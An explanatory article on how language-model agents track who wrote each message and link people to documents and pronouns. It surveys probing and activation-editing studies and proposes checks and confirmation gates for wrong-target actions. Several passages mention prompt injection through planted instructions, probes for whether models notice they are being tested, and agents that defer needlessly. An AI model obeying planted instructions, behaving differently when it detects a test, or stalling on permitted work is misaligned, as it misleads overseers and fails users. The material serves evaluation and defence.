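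Other controls make it unlikely that the edits simply damaged the models. When asked for the last number in the message, or for the product of two numbers, the models still gave the right answer at least 93% of the time.

Removing the mark worked in every model, but installing it barely worked in GLM-5.3-Flash, where it raised the rate of "you" for a user message from zero to about 3%. That model seems to need both the mark and something else to identify a message as its own. The edits never change the role label, so the model may have relied on that too.

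### A game in which authorship decides the move

Agents are rarely asked directly who wrote something. More often, they have to act differently depending on who wrote it, without being told that this matters. Li and colleagues tested this with a number-guessing game. In the system message, the model is told that one player, the setter, thinks of a number and the other guesses it. The next message is something like "I'm the setter for this game. My number is ready", followed by the number of guesses allowed. The user then tells the model that its turn has come.

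If the announcement is labeled "assistant", the model is the setter and should reply "Go ahead". If it is labeled "user", the model should guess a number. The words are the same in both cases, so the right reply depends on whom "I" refers to.

The researchers first ran eight trial games with each model. EXAONE and MiMo failed because they acted as the setter in nearly every game, regardless of who had made the announcement. Both are classed as recognising their own messages when asked directly, so a model that passes the direct question may not act on the answer.

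For the others, the table gives the percentage-point change in how often the model acted as the setter. Removal applies to the model's own announcement and should lower that rate, while installation applies to the user's announcement and should raise it. The second set of rules adds one sentence instructing the model to answer directly if the user asks something that isn't a move in the game.

| Model | First rules: removal, installation | Second rules: removal, installation |
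|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, without reasoning | 0, +5 | 0, +25 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, with reasoning | −41, 0 | −4, 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | −53, +56 | −36, +72 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Not run | −100, +20 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | −8, +52 | 0, +66 |

Thirteen of the 18 edits changed the model's role as predicted, and five had no effect. Random edits changed it by two points at most. No edit worked in the wrong direction, which Li and colleagues stress, but this adds little because there was hardly any room for such a change. In the trial games, these models had always acted as the setter after their own announcement and never after the user's.

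The researchers conclude that the models use the same mark to answer the question and to play the game. The evidence is good for gpt-oss-20b, where all four edits worked. It is less clear for Qwen3.8-27B without reasoning, because removing the mark stopped that model from claiming its own messages but didn't change any of the games. The model may work out its role in the game from some other trace of the label. If an investigator asks such a model "Did you write this?", the answer may not reflect what guided its actions.

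Anyone can run the question and the game through a model's ordinary interface, but probes and edits require access to its internal numbers. A company that rents Claude or GPT-6.2 can therefore test what the model answers and does, while only Anthropic or OpenAI could look inside it for the mark.

### A message's label and its true author

Because the researchers wrote the texts, their test measures whether a model tracks the label on a message, not whether it recognizes its own writing. The label usually matches the real author, but not when a harness labels an agent's words "user". Such mislabeling is one possible explanation for the approvals that nobody typed.

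A model's activations contain information about who actually wrote a text. In *LLM Self-Recognition*, Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) had models write one- or two-sentence summaries of BBC news articles. They averaged the activations over each summary and trained a simple linear probe to tell the models' summaries from ones written by people. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probe's AUROC was 99.2%, which is the chance that it ranks a random summary by the model above a random one by a person (guessing would score 50%). The test used only the summaries, not the articles. Under the same conditions, a score based on how predictable each summary was to the model did no better than chance.

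But people wrote all the other summaries in that test. The probe may have learned to spot AI writing in general, which wouldn't help an agent that reads messages from other agents.

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, compared models with each other and varied both the author and the label. Llama 3.1 70B read answers to the same 20 questions by itself and by four other models. Each answer appeared as an assistant message, as a user message and without any label. The researchers measured how uncertain Llama was about each next token, using entropy:

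*H* = −Σ *pᵥ* log *pᵥ*

where *pᵥ* is the probability the model gives to token *v*. Entropy is zero when the model is sure what comes next. Llama's was lower for its own text than for any other model's, under every label, and the assistant label lowered it further. The other four models were also surest when reading their own text. The effect was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and clearest in those with about 70 billion.

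A model can thus react differently to its own writing without being asked about it. When it is asked, G. and Lindsey found that its answers about authorship depend on whether the words match what it has stored about the question. They told Llama to answer a question and then report whether somebody had inserted the beginning of its answer. In one case, they asked it to think of a food and inserted "Haggis is". Llama usually reported the insertion. They then replaced what the model had stored about the question with what it stores when asked to describe haggis, so that the inserted words matched. Llama now reported that nobody had inserted anything. Across five topics, the probability that Llama reported an insertion was between 0.56 and 0.99 before the replacement. Afterward, it was below 0.01 for four topics and 0.16 for the fifth.

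So the model appears to compare its answer with what it had meant to write. When G. and Lindsey applied only the part of the edit that overlapped with the activations that track surprise and uncertainty, the model's report about an insertion didn't change. That report therefore seems to come from a different process than the model's greater certainty about its own text. G. and Lindsey used simple questions, and nobody knows how well either process works on an agent's long mixture of its own words, tool results and messages from several people.

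In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found that models also judge where a text comes from by its style. The three-label test uses neutral descriptions, which remove that influence, so a model that passes may still misjudge who wrote a message when it is written in someone else's style.

### How the comparison texts change a probe's score

A probe's score measures how well it separates two particular sets of texts, and comparing different sets can give a very different score. Gupta and Tembey (2026) show this in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* with a probe for message roles. They trained it on web documents, changing each text's label but not its content, so the probe had to learn the label rather than the topic. They then measured how strongly it classified passages of outside material as system messages.

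All their comparisons used the same 1,000 harmless texts. On Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the probe scored 0.822 when they compared these with documents containing planted instructions that the model had obeyed. With planted instructions that the model had not obeyed, it scored 0.631. The overall score of 0.707 is an average weighted by the size of the two groups:

(800 × 0.822 + 1,200 × 0.631) / 2,000 = 0.707

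With 1,200 texts in the first group and 800 in the second, the same probe would have scored about 0.746. On Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it the two scores were closer, at 0.802 and 0.757. A developer couldn't use either model's overall score to judge how well the probe reads labels in the company's own chats.

A probe can also score highly by detecting something unrelated to its intended subject. In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) trained a probe to identify web page screenshots that had a banner containing a harmful instruction, and it achieved an AUC of 0.998. It did about as well when they filled the banner with gibberish of the same length, and it couldn't reliably distinguish the gibberish from the instruction. The probe had probably learned to detect the banner, but with only 20 test cases of each kind, they can't rule out that it also detected some of the instruction's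 meaning.

Format can similarly mislead probes meant to detect whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) reports that ordinary probes misclassified more than 94% of prompts that were formatted like tests but came from a normal-use setting. Probes trained on pairs in which format and setting varied separately correctly distinguished test settings from normal use.

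Even the wording around identical tasks can determine the result. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, built probes of the same type from 36 combinations of wording, each pairing a phrase that announced a test with one that suggested normal use. Changing only the second phrase moved the correlation between a model's size and its score from −0.82 to +0.94, so a researcher could have concluded from the same four models that larger models notice tests more, or that they notice them less. The choice of model accounted for 0.8% of the variation in scores. Averaging over many wordings would have helped, whereas adding test items would have made little difference. Noël also recommends applying the same scoring to a direction that carries no relevant information, because such a direction recovered a good part of several published scores.

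The three-label test avoids some of these problems by keeping the text identical and comparing the label's effect with that of an ordinary word. Format is still a problem, as the missing reasoning block showed.

### A proposed test for telling two users apart

None of this shows that a model can tell Priya from Omar. Both write under the label "user", so the factor **1**[*r* = A] is 0 for both and neither gets the mark. If the model distinguishes them, it must do so from the names that the harness adds to their messages. The test proposed below, which has not been published, adapts the three-label method to this case.

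The developer writes many neutral sentences and attributes each one to both senders in turn, using the harness's normal format for names. Half of the messages open by addressing the other person.

| Sender | Message | Last name before the shared words |
|---|---|---|
| Priya | The draft has nine pages | Priya |
| Omar | The draft has nine pages | Omar |
| Priya | Omar, the draft has nine pages | Omar |
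| Omar | Priya, the draft has nine pages | Priya |

The developer trains the probe on messages like those in the first two rows, using only the activations for the words "the draft has nine pages", which are the same every time. The developer then tests it on new sentences in the form of the last two rows. The probe will get these right if it detects who is writing, but not if it only detects which name came last.

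Priya and Omar should each speak first in half of the conversations, so that the order doesn't reveal who sent the message. In some conversations, their colleague Sam should speak between the message and the question, because a model might track only "the current speaker" and "somebody else". The developer should repeat the test with several ways of marking the sender, report every score, and train a control probe on the same items with the senders' names shuffled.

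The test also needs a task that depends on who wrote a message. For example, the system message could tell the agent to send the agenda to whoever says they are chairing the meeting. Priya or Omar then writes "I'm chairing today", some other messages follow, and the agent has to send the agenda without being asked who wrote the announcement. For the causal edit, the developer finds the few directions along which the model's activations for a message differ most between the two senders, and replaces the coordinates of Priya's announcement along those directions with the coordinates of Omar's. If the model uses these directions, the agenda should go to Omar. The same edit along random directions should change nothing, and the model should still correctly answer questions about what the messages say.

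| Agenda goes to the right person | Probe beats its control | Edit redirects the agenda | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The model marks who sent each message and uses the mark |
| Yes | Yes | No | The model finds the sender another way, perhaps by looking back at the name |
| Yes | No | No | It probably looks up the name only when it needs it |
| No | Yes | No | It has the information but doesn't act on it |
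| No | No | No | It isn't separating the senders, or the harness isn't supplying their names |

An agent in the second or third row may still work well, because the edit leaves the sender's name where the model can read it. But it would be more likely to fail than an agent in the first row if the harness later cut that part of the conversation. Passing the test would show that the model distinguishes the two senders, but not that it has linked the right facts to each name. A company without access to the model's internal numbers can still run the agenda task, which is enough to separate the first three rows from the last two.

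## Checking inside a model what it has linked to a name or pronoun

An agent that can tell Priya from Omar still has to link each of them to the right facts. For example, a model might read "Ana has the report. Ben has the invoice. Who has the invoice?" If it stored only the words "Ana", "Ben", "report" and "invoice", it couldn't answer, because the same words would fit a text in which Ana has the invoice. It also has to link "invoice" to "Ben". Researchers call this kind of linking binding.

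The model can't have learned this link in training, because the text has only just introduced it. The link must be somewhere in the activations the model computes as it reads. Researchers look for it with probes and causal edits, as they do for the own-message mark. A developer who can find the link can check whether an agent emailed Ben because it had linked him to the invoice or only because his name came last.

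### Binding IDs

In an early account, *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023), Feng and Steinhardt proposed that a model gives both members of a pair the same internal tag, called a binding ID. If a text pairs Ana with a report and Ben with an invoice, "Ana" and "report" would get ID 0, and "Ben" and "invoice" would get ID 1. To work out who goes with the invoice, the model would look for the person whose ID matches the one on "invoice".

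They also proposed that the model simply adds the ID to its representation of the word:

- activation for a name *e* in pair *k*: *f*(*e*) + *b*(*k*)
- activation for an attribute *a* in pair *k*: *g*(*a*) + *c*(*k*)

Here *f* and *g* represent the words, and *b* and *c* represent the IDs. If this is right, a researcher can swap the IDs without changing the words. Adding *c*(1) − *c*(0) to "report" and subtracting it from "invoice" should make the model answer "Ana".

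Feng and Steinhardt tested this on LLaMA 30B with texts about where people live, such as one person in the capital of France and another in the capital of Thailand. They estimated the difference between the IDs from 500 samples, made the edits, and counted how often the model still gave the answer the text supports.

| Edit | Questions about the person named first | Questions about the person named second |
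|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Swap the IDs on the countries | 0% | 3% |
| Swap the IDs on the people | 0% | 1% |
| Swap both | 97% | 99% |
| Add random vectors of the same size | 97–98% | 100% |

Swapping both sets of IDs makes the pairs match again and restores the right answers, which suggests that the edits did not merely damage the model. IDs estimated from one kind of text also worked on others. With three pairs, the model scored 88% on the capitals questions using IDs from the same task, 71% using IDs from a task about coloured shapes, and 31% using random vectors.

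*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) extended the account to story characters' beliefs. In the stories, two people in a restaurant each fill a container with a drink, and the model is tested on what one of them believes a container holds. The paper found that the model marks characters, containers and drinks by order of appearance. Before it retrieves the answer, its activations hold a pointer such as "the drink mentioned second".

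Researchers tested this in Llama 3 70B by copying activations from one story into another. Suppose the right answer in one story is coffee, which is mentioned after beer, and the right answer in another is tea, which is mentioned first. The researchers copied the activations at the last token of the tea story into the coffee story. When they did this at layer 56 or later, the model answered "tea", so the copied activations already held the answer. When they did it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The activations at those layers held a pointer to the first drink mentioned, which in the coffee story is beer.

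When a story added that one character could see what the other did, the model used another mark to look up the other's actions and update the observer's beliefs. An agent in Priya's position would need a similar mechanism to track that Omar hasn't seen a private message about an unpaid invoice.

### Finding Ben by position, by word or by pointer

With only two pairs, "the second one" is enough to find Ben. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested whether models still rely on position in longer lists. They distinguish three ways of retrieving the answer:

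- By position: "invoice" is in the second pair, so the model fetches the person in the second pair.
- By the word itself, which they call the lexical mechanism: the model looks for whatever it has linked to "invoice".
- By a direct pointer, which they call the reflexive mechanism: on reading "invoice", the model stored a pointer back to "Ben", and the question leads it to that pointer.

The pointer is useful because these models can only look back at earlier words. When the model reads "Ben", it hasn't reached "invoice" yet, so it can't store that word with his name. When it reaches "invoice", it can store "Ben" with it, which makes "What does Ben have?" easier to answer by word.

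Normally all three mechanisms lead to Ben, so the answer doesn't show which one the model used. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore built pairs of texts in which each mechanism leads to a different answer. A similar pair for this example needs two more people.

| Run | Text | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | Ana has the report. Ben has the invoice. Cal has the contract. Dee has the receipt. Who has the invoice? | Ben |
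| B | Ana has the invoice. Ben has the receipt. Dee has the report. Cal has the contract. Who has the report? | Dee |

The researcher copies the last token's activations from run B into run A, at the last layer before the model retrieves a name.

| What the model uses from the copied activations | Its answer in run A |
|---|---|
| The position, "third pair" | Cal |
| The word "report" | Ana |
| The pointer to Dee | Dee |
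| Nothing | Ben |

"Dee" is harder to interpret than the other answers because it is also the right answer in run B, so the edit might have copied the name itself rather than a pointer to it. To rule this out, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the second text so that its answer didn't appear in the first, as if Eva had the report in run B. The model didn't answer with the new name when they edited the same layer, but it did when they edited the next one. The activations at the earlier layer held a pointer, which had nothing to refer to in the first text.

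The researchers tested nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on two tasks. They tested two of these models on all ten tasks, which included texts about who played which instrument and who drove which vehicle where. The pattern was much the same throughout. With 20 groups in the list, position almost entirely determined the answer for groups at either end, but accounted for only about 20% of answers for those in the middle.

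Many of the other answers in the middle were near misses. For example, a copied "tenth" might produce the ninth or eleventh item. The direct pointer mattered most when the wanted item came first in its group, as in "Who has the invoice?", and the word mattered most when the wanted item came last.

The edits deliberately set the mechanisms against one another, whereas in ordinary text they agree, so the 20% is not a success rate. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues made position agree with whichever of the other two mechanisms was stronger, the model consistently gave the answer those two pointed to.

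They summarised the pattern in a formula that gives each group *i* a score:

score(*i*) = *w*ₚₒₛ · *N*(*i*; *p*, σ(*p*)²) + *w*ₗₑₓ[*l*] · **1**[*i* = *l*] + *w*ᵣₑ𝒻[*r*] · **1**[*i* = *r*]

The position, the word and the pointer indicate groups *p*, *l* and *r*, and the *w* terms are weights. *N* is a bell curve around *p*, so position also adds weight to neighbouring groups. The curve's width, σ(*p*), is greatest in the middle of the list. The word and the pointer each add weight to only one group. The table shows how closely the formula matched Gemma 2 2B's answers, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

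| Formula | Wanted item first in its group | Wanted item last in its group |
|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Without position | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Without the word | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Without the pointer | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| An exact position and nothing else | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Every group equally likely | 0.44 | 0.49 |

Using position may fail in the middle of a list because the model represents neighbouring positions there too similarly. The activations for the first and last groups were easy to tell apart from the rest, but those for the middle groups overlapped, and they overlapped more in longer lists.

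Gur-Arieh and colleagues also put filler sentences between the groups. Gemma 2 2B behaved much the same when the text was ten times as long. With 10,000 tokens of filler, the word had less influence, and information about position almost disappeared from the first half of the list, except for the first group.

A model may still be able to recover a link that a probe can no longer find. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), a probe could barely tell an object's own colours from another object's, and within about 16 filler sentences it couldn't tell them apart at all. The models apparently go back to the original sentence when asked a question, instead of carrying the link along.

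### What a crowded group chat might do

Nobody has run these edits on a real group chat, so this example is an inference. Suppose twenty people post what they have, and Ben's "I have the invoice" is the tenth message. The agent would have only a rough idea of the message's position, so it would rely more on the word "invoice" and the pointer to Ben. That should work if only one person mentions an invoice. If Cal and Dee mention invoices too, the word fits all three, and the agent's rough sense of position might lead it to pick someone who posted just before or after Ben.

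A developer can test this without looking inside the model, by moving Ben's message through the chat and recording whom the agent names. If position is the problem, errors should be most common when the message is in the middle, and the wrong answers should mostly be people who posted just before or after Ben. If the agent names whoever writes most, the cause is probably something else. Giving each document a distinct label, such as "invoice 114", should help if the word has become ambiguous, but not if the harness has cut Ben's message.

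Newer models may do better. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, gave models the text "Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares, and Alice consumes drinks" and asked what Bob prepares. To answer "drinks", a model has to link one word to two people in different ways. Most of the models they tested struggled, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3.2, but Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded.

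### How training produces the links

To find out how binding IDs arise, Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch on five-token prompts. For example, the right answer to "Ana report Ben invoice Ben" would be "invoice".

They averaged the activations at the last token over many prompts that repeated the name from the first pair, did the same for the second pair, and used the two averages as the IDs. They then subtracted one ID and added the other, using names that hadn't contributed to the averages. They counted a flip only if the network then gave the other person's attribute, which here would be "report".

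| Training data | Flips |
|---|---|
| About 20,000 tokens, any of which could be a name or an attribute | 100% |
| The same, but each token was always a name or always an attribute | 44% |
| Only five different tokens | 23% |

Li and Webb conclude that varied training data matters more than the network's architecture. A simpler network without attention, the component that lets a language model look back at earlier words, also reached 100%. They argue that a network trained on data with little variety can succeed by learning shortcuts tied to particular words, but that with more variety those shortcuts stop working and the network has to represent the link itself.

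A network can also get the answers right before it develops such a mechanism. Li and Webb saw this in a related task, continuing patterns such as ABA and ABB. When a 12-layer network with a vocabulary of 50 tokens first reached 95% accuracy, the equivalent edit never changed its answer. The edit began to work only after about 6.5 times as much training.

These networks are tiny compared with the models behind current agents, and they were trained on far less varied data. The result may still matter to a company that trains a model further on its own chats. If Ben has the invoice in every chat, the model could learn to link invoices to Ben even when someone else has the invoice in the current chat. The company should include test chats in which Ana has the invoice.

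### What happens with a pronoun

If the instruction is "Email him", the agent has to work out whom "him" refers to before it can use any link to the invoice. *Can LLMs Detect Ambiguous Plural Reference?* (Dang, Nouwen and Poesio, 2025) studies sentences in which a pronoun has several possible referents. In one, an engineer attaches an engine to a boxcar and sends "it" to London. "It" could be the engine, the boxcar or the train they form.

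This study used prompts and word probabilities and did not edit the models' internals. When the researchers asked Aya-Expanse-8B and Qwen2.5-7B directly whether "it" was ambiguous in ambiguous sentences, both said yes every time. They also correctly called the pronoun unambiguous in 97.7% of the clear sentences, so they weren't just agreeing with the question. But when the question offered a list of referents, the models almost never chose "any of the above". When asked to list every possible referent, Aya always named one object, and Qwen named both in half of the cases.

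An agent filling in an email address is in a similar position to a model choosing from that list. If a developer asks it separately whether "them" is ambiguous, it may answer correctly and still email one group without asking which was meant. Both models are small. The researchers also didn't give people the same prompts, so people's answers might have varied with the wording too.

Dang, Nouwen and Poesio later looked inside models in *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (2026). They used sentence openings such as "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at", which a model can continue with "them". They then replaced some of the model's activations with those from a version that had "her bike" in place of "her sister", where "them" no longer fits, and looked for the places in the model where this made "them" less likely.

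In Qwen3-1.7B, the effect was concentrated in a few attention heads, the parts of a model that fetch information from earlier words. One head in the middle layers seems to assemble the group, and two in a later layer select the people the pronoun will refer to. But the researchers kept only openings that the model already continued with "them". Their results don't show what happens inside a model when "them" could mean either of two groups, as in Priya's message about the client and the reviewers.

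A model can also choose the right pronoun for the wrong reason. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) used texts in which a technician goes by "they" and a customer by "she", followed by a sentence about the technician with the pronoun left blank. A model might fill in "they" because it has linked that pronoun to the technician, "she" because it was the most recent pronoun, or "he" because of a stereotype about technicians.

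A formula combining these three influences closely matched the behaviour of ten models, scoring between 0.915 and 0.995 on the scale used for *Mixing Mechanisms*. Leaving out the link usually made little difference, and for two models it improved the match. Leaving out both recency and stereotype worsened the match the most for nearly every model.

Choosing a pronoun for a known person is the reverse of working out whom a pronoun refers to, so these proportions may not carry over to an agent that reads "Email him", though the same shortcuts could still affect it. If Ben is always the last man mentioned, a test can't show whether the agent used the link or just the latest name.

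### A referent-swap check for an agent

The check below applies these methods together to an agent's action. None of the studies described here included this check. The developer gives the agent a test email account and the instruction "Email whoever has the invoice."

1. **Swap the referent in the text.** With "Ana has the report. Ben has the invoice", the email should go to Ben. With the two documents exchanged, it should go to Ana. With the two original sentences in reverse order, it should still go to Ben. An agent that fails here has a fault that the developer can see without any edit.
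2. **Edit the activations.** The developer also runs the agent on "Cleo has the invoice. Dan has the report." They copy the activations at the end of this instruction into the original run, before the agent retrieves a name.
3. **Run the controls.** The developer repeats the edit with a random change of the same size. They also copy activations from "Dan has the report. Cleo has the invoice", where the invoice is in the same place as in the original. The email should still go to Ben in both cases.

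Using new names in the other text makes the result of the edit easier to interpret, for the same reason that "beer" was informative in the restaurant stories.

| Who gets the email after the edit | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Ana | The edit moved a pointer to the first pair, and the agent acted on it |
| Cleo | The edit copied the finished answer |
| Ben | The edit missed whatever the agent uses |
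| Nobody, or an invalid address | The edit damaged the model |

With only two people, this edit mainly tests retrieval by position, because a pointer to Cleo has no target in the original text. To also test retrieval by word and by pointer, the developer can use the text with Ana, Ben, Cal and Dee. After any edit, the agent should still write a sensible message and correctly answer questions unrelated to who has what.

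To test a pronoun, the developer can write a text about two men, Ben and Carl, and show whom the pronoun refers to with wording such as "Ben is waiting for a reply. Email him." The paired text says that Carl is waiting. Each man should be named last in half of the items.

A developer can't rely on a probe alone to decide where to edit. In Qwen3-32B, Bogdan and Lindsey found that the activations for one character's description also carry information about the previous character. A probe might therefore find "Ana has the report" in the activations for Ben's sentence. But when asked which character had a given trait, the model used the activations for that character's own description, so editing the copy in Ben's sentence would probably do nothing.

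The right place also varies between models. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) describes how models update a link when an object moves from one box to another. One group of attention heads took part in this update in some models but not in Gemma 9B. The developer should therefore use one set of prompts to find the place in each model and another set to measure the effect.

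Prakash and colleagues edited only runs that the model had answered correctly, which helps to explain how it succeeds but not why it fails. An investigator could instead start from a failure, such as an agent emailing Ana when it should have emailed Ben, who has the invoice. They can copy in activations from a similar run where the agent correctly chose the person with the invoice. If the email now goes to Ben, the fault was probably in how the model linked the person to the invoice or retrieved that link. If it still goes to Ana, the fault may lie later, such as in the address book.

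Most of the evidence behind this check comes from short texts that the researchers wrote or generated for their experiments.

| Part of the check | Where researchers have shown it |
|---|---|
| Swapping a link changes the answer | Texts with two or three pairs, and five-token prompts in small networks |
| An edit can move a pointer without copying the answer | Stories about two characters, and template lists of up to 20 groups |
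| The mechanisms still operate in long texts | Template lists with up to 10,000 tokens of filler about nobody in particular |
| Edits change which pronoun a model chooses | Single sentences and short templates, not real conversations |
| An edit to a link redirects an email or a file operation | Not yet shown |

The number-guessing game comes closest to the last row because edits in that game changed what a model did. But those edits involved the own-message mark, not a link between a person and a document.

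A developer could keep adding real chat messages between the two sentences about Ana and Ben until the edit no longer redirects the email. If the unedited agent still writes to Ben at that length, it is probably identifying him in some way that the edit doesn't affect. If it writes to other people instead, the link itself may be failing.

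## Making an agent confirm its target before it acts

A developer can prevent many wrong-target actions without looking inside the model. Suppose Priya tells the agent to "email Alex about the launch". The harness can hold the email until the agent has matched "Alex" to one person in the company's records, and the agent can ask Priya if it finds no clear match. It is hard to decide how much evidence the agent should need, because an agent that checks every name with Priya won't save her time.

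### From "Alex" to one address

In *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, Babu and Indukuri describe a check they call an action gate, which runs after the agent picks a tool and before the tool runs.

1. List the targets the tool needs. An email tool needs a recipient, and it can also take a thread to reply in and a document to attach.
2. Search the records for every candidate. For "Alex", these could include the contact list, recent emails and calendar invitations. The search should be generous, because the later steps can reject a candidate but can't add one.
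3. Give each candidate a score from 0 to 1 for how well it fits the instruction and the records.
4. Apply two limits. The best score, *s*₁, must exceed a minimum τ, and its lead over the runner-up's score, *s*₂, must exceed a margin δ: *s*₁ > τ and *s*₁ − *s*₂ > δ.
5. Record the evidence for the choice, such as the person's identifier, job and last message about the launch.
6. Run the tool if every required target passes. Otherwise, ask a question that names the candidates and says how they differ.

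The scores below are invented, with a minimum of 0.80 and a margin of 0.20.

| What the records show | Alex Chen | Alex Kumar | Lead | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen runs the launch, and Kumar works in customer support | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.63 | The agent emails Chen |
| Both wrote to Priya about the launch this week | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.06 | It asks, because the lead is too small |
| Neither has any link to the launch, but Chen wrote to Priya last month | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.30 | It asks, because the best score is too low |

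The margin matters because each score is a separate rating. If the scores were probabilities that added up to 1, a candidate above 0.80 would leave less than 0.20 for all the others. It would always lead by more than 0.60, so the margin would never stop the agent from acting.

When one action has several targets, the agent needs a higher minimum confidence in each. If it has a 95% chance of being right about each of the recipient, the thread and the attachment, and the errors are independent, it has only about an 86% chance (0.95³) of being right about all three. Once an instruction mentions an attachment, the agent has to identify that too. If Priya writes "email Alex the launch plan", it must work out which plan she means as well as which Alex.

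If the search leaves out the right candidate, a wrong one can score well with no close runner-up, and no limit helps. This omission caused most RepoRef failures, so a developer should test the search separately from the gate.

### What the gate prevented and what it withheld

Babu and Indukuri tried six methods on 60 constructed office tasks involving email, calendars, documents, customer records and issue tickets. They ran every task with five models (Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B and two of Amazon's Nova models), for a total of 300 runs per method. The table converts their percentages into numbers of runs.

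| Method | Right target | Wrong target | Held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct execution | 222 | 78 | 0 |
| Direct, with only the tools that resemble the request | 225 | 72 | 3 |
| Direct, with only the tools needed for the next step | 223 | 77 | 0 |
| Direct, with a list of candidate targets | 222 | 78 | 0 |
| Confidence gate | 95 | 0 | 205 |
| Stricter gate that also required recorded evidence | 78 | 0 | 222 |

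Agents that acted directly hit the wrong target in 26.0% of runs. With the confidence gate they never did, but the share of tasks completed fell from 74.0% to 31.7%. Showing the models a list of candidates made no difference, so they had to be allowed to stop as well as given information. The stricter gate blocked another 17 correct actions and prevented no further errors, since none remained.

The gate in this test was a prompt that had the model compare the candidates and hold back if the choice wasn't clear. Nobody calibrated the scores, so the results don't show which minimum score or margin works best.

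Whether the gate was worth having depends on what mistakes and delays cost. Compared with direct execution, it prevented 78 wrong actions and withheld 222 − 95 = 127 correct ones. It therefore pays if

78 × (cost of a wrong action) > 127 × (cost of a needless deferral)

or if a wrong action costs more than about 1.6 times as much as a needless deferral. This treats the other 78 deferrals as free because they prevented mistakes. Priya would still have to answer those questions, though. If all 205 deferrals cost the same, a wrong action has to cost more than 205/78, or about 2.6 times as much as a deferral.

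The paper reports an over-clarification rate of 0%, which hides this drawback. The rate covers only tasks in which a single record plausibly fitted the request. It leaves out tasks with two people called Alex or two similar documents, even when the records pointed to one of them according to the answer key. Only 25 of the gate's 205 deferrals were on truly ambiguous tasks. The other 180 were on tasks with a recoverable target, and the gate deferred in 65% of all such runs. Some of those deferrals were still useful, because direct execution chose the wrong target in 53 runs on these tasks. But direct execution made no mistakes with similar documents, customer accounts or near-duplicate records, so a gate could only slow those tasks down.

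Both the gate and the direct methods might do better in an office than they did in the test. The test ended a run when the agent held back, whereas in an office Priya could answer and let it finish. The direct methods told the models to act, so the 26.0% doesn't show how often they would guess if they were free to ask.

The 26.0% figure also doesn't estimate how often agents pick the wrong target in real work. The published percentages imply that 65 of the 78 wrong actions came from 13 tasks. Five of these were truly ambiguous, and the other eight involved choosing a calendar event by its timing, which direct execution got wrong every time. Without those eight, direct execution's error rate would have been 38 out of 260, or 14.6%. All five models missed the same events, so the answer key is also worth checking.

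The break-even point also depends on the error rate. Suppose a company's agent takes 1,000 actions, 10 of them on the wrong target, and a gate would hold back 200, including all 10. For the gate to break even, a wrong action would have to cost 20 times as much as a deferral. A developer can find the company's own figures by running the gate for a few weeks without letting it stop any actions, recording when it would have asked for confirmation, and having people check whether the agent chose the right target.

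### When a question is worth its cost

Let *p* be the chance that the agent's best guess is wrong, *H* the harm if it acts on the wrong target, and *c* the cost of asking, including the delay. Acting has an expected cost of *pH*. Asking costs *c*, if the answer settles the matter. The agent should therefore ask when

*pH* > *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c*/*H*

The table applies this to a request to read or delete a file. The figures are invented, and a question takes one minute of the user's time.

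| What happens to the wrong file | Harm | Ask if the chance of error exceeds | Expected loss at a 5% chance of error | Best choice at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reads it | 2 minutes | 50% | 0.1 minutes | Read |
| The agent deletes it, but there is a backup | 10 minutes | 10% | 0.5 minutes | Delete |
| The agent deletes the only copy | 600 minutes | 0.17% | 30 minutes | Ask |

One minimum score can't suit every action. If a score of 0.80 means an 80% chance of being right, an agent that asks for confirmation only below that score would ask too often before reading a file and far too rarely before deleting the only copy. Babu and Indukuri grade actions from low risk (reading) to critical (deleting, cancelling or closing), but use the grades only to weigh mistakes afterwards. A developer could also set a different minimum score for each grade.

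The table also shows that making a backup can do more good than asking a question, because a backup reduces the harm of every mistake the agent makes, including those it makes when it is sure of its target. However, even reading a file can lead to harm that nobody can undo, for example if the agent opens a colleague's salary file and quotes it in a group chat.

This rule is a simple case of what decision theorists call the value of information, an idea that *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces to Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give a version for language-model agents that also covers questions whose answers settle only part of the matter:

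gain(*q*) = Σ *p*(*y*) *V*(*b* after *y*) − *V*(*b*)

Here *b* is the agent's set of beliefs about what the user wants, *V*(*b*) is the expected value of the best action given those beliefs, and the sum runs over the possible answers *y* to question *q*. The agent picks the question with the largest gain and, if that gain exceeds *c*, asks it. If every answer would identify the target with certainty, the gain is *pH*, as before.

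Dong and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash estimate all these quantities themselves, including how a user might reply. The tasks ranged from guessing an animal, worth 1 point, to diagnosing a disease, worth 10 points. Their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

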